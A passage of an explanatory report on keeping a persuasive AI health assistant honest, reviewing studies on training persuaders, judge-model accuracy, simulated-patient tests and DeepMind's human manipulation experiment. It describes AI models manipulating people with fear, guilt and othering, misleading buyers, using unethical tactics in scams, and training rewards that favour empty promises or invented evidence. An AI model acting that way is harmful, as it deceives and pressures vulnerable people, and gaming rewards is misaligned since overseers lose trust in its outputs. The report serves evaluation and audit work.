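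Measuring a listener's state of mind can also make a persuader more effective. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, asked a simulated listener three yes-or-no questions after every turn, including whether it felt more open to the proposal, and rewarded the persuader for improvements. The listener fully agreed in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without these questions. None of the questions asked whether the listener felt pressured, although the reward formula allows for one that does. The simulated listeners did resist repetition and bossy language, which somewhat penalized pushing too hard. A flu service that used this method could add a question about pressure, with a negative weight, and a check on accuracy, since someone who believes a comforting falsehood may feel no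 pressure.

### A negotiating agent in production

All of these experiments used simulated audiences for training, and only El and Zou tested a trained model's persuasion on people. Alibaba's travel business, Fliggy, went further with an agent that contacts hotel managers and tries to negotiate room prices, described in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The agent must not overpromise or make things up, and it must distinguish between several similar prices, such as what the guest pays and what the hotel receives.

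Its reward has three parts. A model trained on experts' preferences scores each reply. A judge model then adds or subtracts points for tone and for following the company's procedure, and simple text-matching rules do the same for wrong figures, bad formatting and forbidden phrases. Let *R* be the preference score and *E* the sum of all the other points, cut off at −100 and 100. When *R* is positive, the total reward is

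*R* × (1 + *E*/100).

This keeps training stable but makes the limits rather weak. A well-liked reply's reward can't fall below zero, however many rules it breaks. Suppose, for illustration, that one reply has a preference score of 4 and loses 50 points for an empty promise, while an honest reply scores 1.5 and loses nothing. The first gets a reward of 2 and the second 1.5, so training favours the reply with the empty promise. Because *E* is a sum, 50 points for a warm tone would also cancel the deduction. The flu service should total style points separately from deductions for breaking its limits.

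The agent did better commercially than the company's older dialogue system when Zeng and colleagues compared them in 9,653 real conversations. The share of hotels that responded after the opening words rose from 46.7% to 58.9%, and the share of price requests that ended in agreement rose from 19.3% to 25.3%, about the same rate as human negotiators. Experts also tried the agent on 45 conversations in which an earlier model had gone wrong. It fixed 42 at least partly, 34 of them cleanly. Models trained with two simpler methods each fixed 42 at least partly too, but only 14 and 18 cleanly.

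These results show that a company can build checks into the training of a persuasive agent and still get a commercially useful product. They don't show that the checks kept the agent honest, because the live test measured responses and agreements, not false claims or broken promises. The older system was a different kind of program, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the checks from the effect of a better model. Versions trained by other methods did not meet the company's requirements for stability and compliance, so the live test did not include them. Hotel managers also know their own prices and negotiate for a living, which gives them more protection than a patient has when asking about side effects.

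The company's way of correcting faults would suit a health service. When staff notice a new fault, such as the agent using an internal term with a hotel, they add a rule or change the judge's instructions and resume training, without collecting new preferences. This only corrects faults that somebody notices, and a plausible false promise is harder to notice than jargon.

### A training plan for the flu assistant

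The safest plan on this evidence is to fine-tune the assistant on approved conversations and not reward it for bookings. If the service decides that it needs the extra bookings, it could train as follows:

1. Start from the approved conversations, and keep penalties in the reward for as long as training continues.
2. Charge for every violation separately, and never let good style or a booking reduce the charge.
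3. Reward accurate beliefs about flu and the vaccine, not belief shift.
4. Have ordinary software compare every statement about a booking with the booking system, so that claiming a failed booking succeeded never earns a reward.
5. Include anxious, confused and easily led people among the simulated patients, and count violations for each group separately.
6. Save a copy of the model at regular intervals, and release the most effective copy that meets every limit.

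Item 6 departs from what Williams and colleagues expect developers to do, which is to release the copy with the highest reward. In the Old Bailey trials without a penalty, that copy would have been a prosecutor that invented evidence in nearly every case. The service should also decide in advance what to do if no copy meets the limits. In that case it would have to go back to the model it started with, and the people who paid for the training may not want to.

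The plan may need changing for larger models. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with 14 billion parameters, but did not train one close to the size of today's leading systems. A more capable model might find honest arguments more readily, which would make the limits easier to keep. But it might also be better at finding what the judge misses.

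## Testing whether the limits hold in use

The flu service has written its limits and built them into training, but a model can pass every check in training and still break the rules with real patients. To find out whether its model does, the service needs questions that people can answer, a judge model whose answers match theirs, tests over whole conversations and, finally, tests on people.

### Questions a rater can answer

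Each clause first has to become a question that two people would answer the same way after reading the same material. "Is this message manipulative?" is too vague. These would work better:

| Clause | Question | What the rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Does this sentence make a claim about flu or the vaccine that is missing from the approved list? | The message and the list |
| Exaggeration | Is this wording stronger than the approved wording? | The two wordings side by side |
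| Fear | Does this message mention a danger without giving its probability? | The message |
| Fear | After the person said no, did the assistant's reply contain an appeal or a question? | The conversation |
| Intensity | Did the assistant ask the person to book more than twice? | The conversation |

Judge models seem to work better when a question has two possible answers than when it has finer ones. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. A judge model chose one of four descriptions of what had happened to the disputed claim. Where two people had agreed on the answer, the model gave the same one only 44.9% of the time. When the researchers merged the four options into two (the chatbot kept the claim or dropped it), agreement rose to 85.2%.

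### Labels from people, then a judge model

Next, two people label the same sample of messages without seeing each other's answers or the judge model's. The sample should include subtle violations as well as obvious ones.

Percentage agreement makes raters look better than they are when violations are rare, because two people who flag almost nothing will nearly always agree. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Write *p*ₒ for the share of messages on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ for the share on which they would agree by chance. Then

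κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 messages, five of them the same. They agree on 90 messages, but chance alone would produce agreement on 82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If kappa is as low as 0.44, the service should rewrite the question before giving it to a judge model.

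How well people agree with each other is a sensible standard for a judge model's agreement with them. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tested chatbot replies for rule violations, reported a kappa of 0.71 between the judge model and people, and 0.76 between one person and another.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes an acceptance test for judge models that the service could copy. A judge had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70, and people could reject no more than 15% of the statements it called lies. It had to meet both thresholds on 30 examples that the researchers used while writing its instructions, and on another 30 that people labelled only after the instructions were final. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed. Thirty examples is very few, so the service would need more for each clause.

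Results also depend on how hard the examples are. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used a judge model to find eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. The judge's accuracy was 94.8% on clear examples but 57.3% on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Outside experts agreed with the judge slightly more than with laypeople, but both levels of agreement were close to chance (0.15 and −0.05 on a scale similar to kappa). The difficulty therefore lies partly in the concepts, and a better model may not remove it.

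### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 2% of the assistant's messages break a rule, and the judge model is right 95% of the time about violations and about acceptable messages (illustrative figures). Out of 10,000 messages, the results would be:

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

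Only 190 of the 680 alarms, or 28%, are correct. In general, if a share *v* of messages break a rule, and the judge flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the acceptable ones, the share of correct alarms is

*vs* / (*vs* + (1 − *v*)*f*).

In a test sample where half the messages break a rule, the same judge's alarms would be right 95% of the time. A service that knew only this figure would greatly overestimate how often the alarms would be right after launch.

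This is another reason to replace flagged sentences with approved wording instead of blocking the messages, because the 490 mistakes would then do little harm. A person should read each flagged message before the service records a violation or withdraws the assistant, which means reading 680 messages instead of 10,000.

A second judge model could reduce the false alarms. If the service acted only when both judges flagged a message, and their errors were independent, 88% of alarms would be correct, but missed violations would rise from 10 to about 20. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because the same borderline messages tend to confuse both models.

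The share of messages flagged is also a poor estimate of the share that break a rule. Here the judge flags 6.8%, although the true figure is 2%. The service can correct for this:

*v* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.02.

However, if the judge actually flags 6% of acceptable messages and still flags 6.8% of the service's messages overall, the estimate falls to 0.9%, so an error of one percentage point in the judge's false positive rate more than halves it.

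People should therefore also read a random sample of messages, regardless of the judge's verdict. This is a slow way to find the judge's misses, because only one in 932 of the messages it passes breaks a rule. A sample of 300 passed messages has about a 72% chance of containing no violation. The service could sample more conversations with people who have mentioned grief or serious illness, where a missed violation would do the most harm.

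### Whole conversations with simulated patients

Some problems are visible only across a whole conversation, such as when the assistant asks someone to book for the third time or never mentions side effects. To test for these before launch, the service can have language models play patients who are forgetful, grieving, afraid of needles or at high risk, and run complete conversations between them and the assistant.

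Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, used this method to test whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks and whether they avoid unethical tactics. They wrote 472 unethical tasks, such as financial scams, and 100 neutral ones. Eight models attempted the unethical tasks, with GPT-4o usually playing the person to be persuaded. People checked for refusals, and a judge model scored each of 15 unethical tactics from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

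Most of the models did not refuse consistently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most tasks but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each model's tactics score covers only the tasks it accepted, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the judge. Still, refusing to run a scam clearly doesn't guarantee that a model will use fair methods in other tasks.

The neutral tasks are closer to the flu service's, since no model is likely to refuse to promote a vaccine. When Liu and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the other party's vulnerabilities, its scores rose from 1.29 to 1.77 for manipulative emotional appeals and from 0.70 to 1.28 for guilt-tripping. This supports the intensity clause's limit on the personal data the assistant can read. Deadlines and other pressures raised GPT-4o's average score on neutral tasks from 0.24 to 0.29, so the service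 should also run its tests with a booking target in the instructions.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game in which it had to trick another model into saying a secret word, and nearly every one in which it had to play a con artist.

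GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright to argue for a false claim, but it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. A test that counted only refusals would have missed these corrections. When GPT-5.6 Sol did argue for the false claim, it convinced the simulated listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A model can therefore score low on a test of deceptive persuasion because it usually doesn't argue for false claims, even if it is very convincing when it does.

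Dementaviciute and colleagues measured persuasive success, so their results don't show whether current models avoid unethical tactics when pursuing a harmless goal. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) come closer to showing this in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, where they tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six settings. In one setting, a scripted buyer asks a seller five factual questions, and ordinary software compares the answers with the product's true record. How often the sellers misled the buyer depended mainly on how good the product was. The flu service could use the same design, with scripted patients for whom the honest answer is discouraging, such as the transplant patient whom the vaccine protects less well.

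Neither study supports relying on a supplier's published manipulation score. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how often they manipulated in each of five settings, and the average correlation between the rankings was 0.055. Dementaviciute and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between the eight tests they considered reliable. The average was zero for the five models tested through their providers' systems, a group that included the most capable models. A model that rarely manipulates in negotiation or debate may do so more often when texting patients about flu.

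### Google DeepMind's test on people

Tests with simulated patients can be misleading. Akbulut and colleagues instructed a model to manipulate and found manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users, but in only 30.3% of its replies to people. Simulations also can't show how much a message influences a real person.

Akbulut and colleagues ran an experiment with 10,101 participants in the UK (3,590), the US (3,749) and India (2,762). Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100, before and after learning more about it. The funds and supplements were fictitious. About a third of the participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to use manipulative cues in pursuit of a hidden goal. Another third talked to the same model when it had only the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. The rest read cards that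 argued for one side.

Participants could then act on their view, for example by giving up part of a bonus. The table's first three rows cover only people who initially leaned against the side the model or cards promoted.

| Outcome | Instructions to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Changed sides on an investment | 65% | 62% | 35% |
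| Changed sides on a supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Donated to a policy group | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Invested bonus money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Both versions of the model were better than the cards at changing minds about policies and investments. For supplements, only the version instructed to manipulate was. The effect on spending was clear only for investments. The cards were unusually persuasive in the health experiment, perhaps because they were written as reviews by other users, and people found the health chatbot repetitive.

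Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a service whose patients come from several communities shouldn't assume that test results from one group apply to the others.

### Manipulative cues and changed minds

The judge model counted cues only in the policy conversations. They appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and *othering*, which means blaming or disparaging another group. Although the model used cues more often when instructed to manipulate, it was not significantly better at changing people's views on policy or getting them to act.

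People were persuaded less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those with othering or attempts to cast doubt on other sources. This doesn't show that fear and guilt backfired, because the model may have used them when somebody was already resisting, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of associations they tested.

A rule that bans tactics needs a different test from a rule that caps effects. If the flu assistant stops sending guilt messages, patients benefit from not receiving them, even if just as many book appointments. But the service still doesn't know how far the remaining messages move people. A cap on belief change, on the other hand, would allow a guilt message that upsets the grieving daughter without changing her mind. The service therefore needs to check transcripts for the tactics and ask patients questions to measure the effects.

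The policy result suggests that an operator may lose little persuasion by banning manipulative cues, but the health result is less encouraging. In the health conversations, 55% of people changed sides when the AI was instructed to manipulate them, compared with 41% when it wasn't, a statistically significant difference. Nobody counted the cues in those conversations, and the AI given only a goal also had to avoid deception, so the extra effect may have come from false claims rather than pressure. Either way, a health service can't assume that its AI will be as persuasive with limits as without them.

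### Warnings and labels for users

Another approach is to help people protect themselves. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that argued against their views. Some first read a short warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side.

The warning cut the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%), based on the average of the percentage reductions across topics. People without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning reduced the shift by about two points, which looks closer to a quarter. Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no clear additional effect. In the bookshop experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference, so warnings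 may work better for political views than for shopping.

After a chatbot's third reply, the interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* shows a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels mark the replies that apply emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users can open a labelled reply to see the exact phrase, the tactic's name and the hidden incentive behind it.

In an experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. Those who saw the labels moved 3.3 points towards that goal, compared with 15.3 for those who didn't, a reduction of 78%. The people who saw the labels also received a notice, and no group received the notice alone, so a plain warning might have accounted for part of the reduction. Even with the labels, people offered no resistance in 40.5%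 of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in 4.6%.

The labels came from a plan that the researchers had the chatbot write before each reply, which an outside tool wouldn't have. Two people identifying tactics from the text alone agreed only moderately with each other (kappas of 0.35 to 0.49), and a language model barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). The flu service could read its own assistant's plans, but if it knew a message was manipulative, it should block the message instead of labelling it.

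Neither experiment shows whether these protections also make people distrust accurate messages, because no group in either one talked to an honest chatbot. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole, with an estimated fall of 0.8 points out of 100. But people can trust AI in general and still discount what a particular chatbot tells them. Users who saw the labels rated the chatbot's intentions much less favorably, at 3.5 out of 7 instead of 5.0. That chatbot was manipulating them, so they were right to trust it less.

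For the flu service this is a serious gap. The woman's estimate of the vaccine's effect started at 10, when the evidence supported 40 (illustrative figures). If a warning halved the effect of an accurate explanation, she would end up at 25 instead of 40. The service should tell people that the assistant is meant to get them to book, and it should link to the full evidence. Before adding a stronger warning, it should test whether the warning leaves people who get accurate messages further from the evidence.

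### Records for an outside auditor

An auditor who arrives in spring can't reconstruct what the assistant sent in November unless the service kept the right records. Zaman and colleagues logged each run's instructions, messages, use of other software and true facts, which is a good starting point. The flu service would need to log more, because its auditor also has to judge the people who ran the system.

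| Record | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Each version of the model, its instructions, rewards and penalties, with dates | Whether the assistant had a goal that patients didn't know about |
| Full conversations, including messages the service blocked or replaced | Whether the assistant obeys the limits or depends on the filter |
| The personal data, approved claims and appointment numbers available for each message | Whether a claim was true when the assistant sent it |
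| The judge model's version, questions and verdicts, and each reviewer's labels before any discussion | Whether the judge agrees with people, and people with one another |
| The sampling method and the results of every human review | The true violation rate, including what the judge missed |
| Answers before and after conversations, the number of people who didn't answer, and results for the group contacted late | Whether people end up further from the evidence |
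| Every change to a limit, with the reason, the approver and the booking figures at the time | Whether the service relaxed a limit to win bookings |
| Contracts, payments and staff targets tied to bookings | Whether somebody profits from steering patients |

The conversations contain health information, so the service should replace names with codes. It should keep the same code for each person all winter so the auditor can count how often the assistant contacted them.

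The auditor should choose which conversations to read, since a service could pick honest ones that give a false impression of the rest. The auditor also needs permission to send test patients to the live assistant without notice, because the version patients use may differ from the one in the records.
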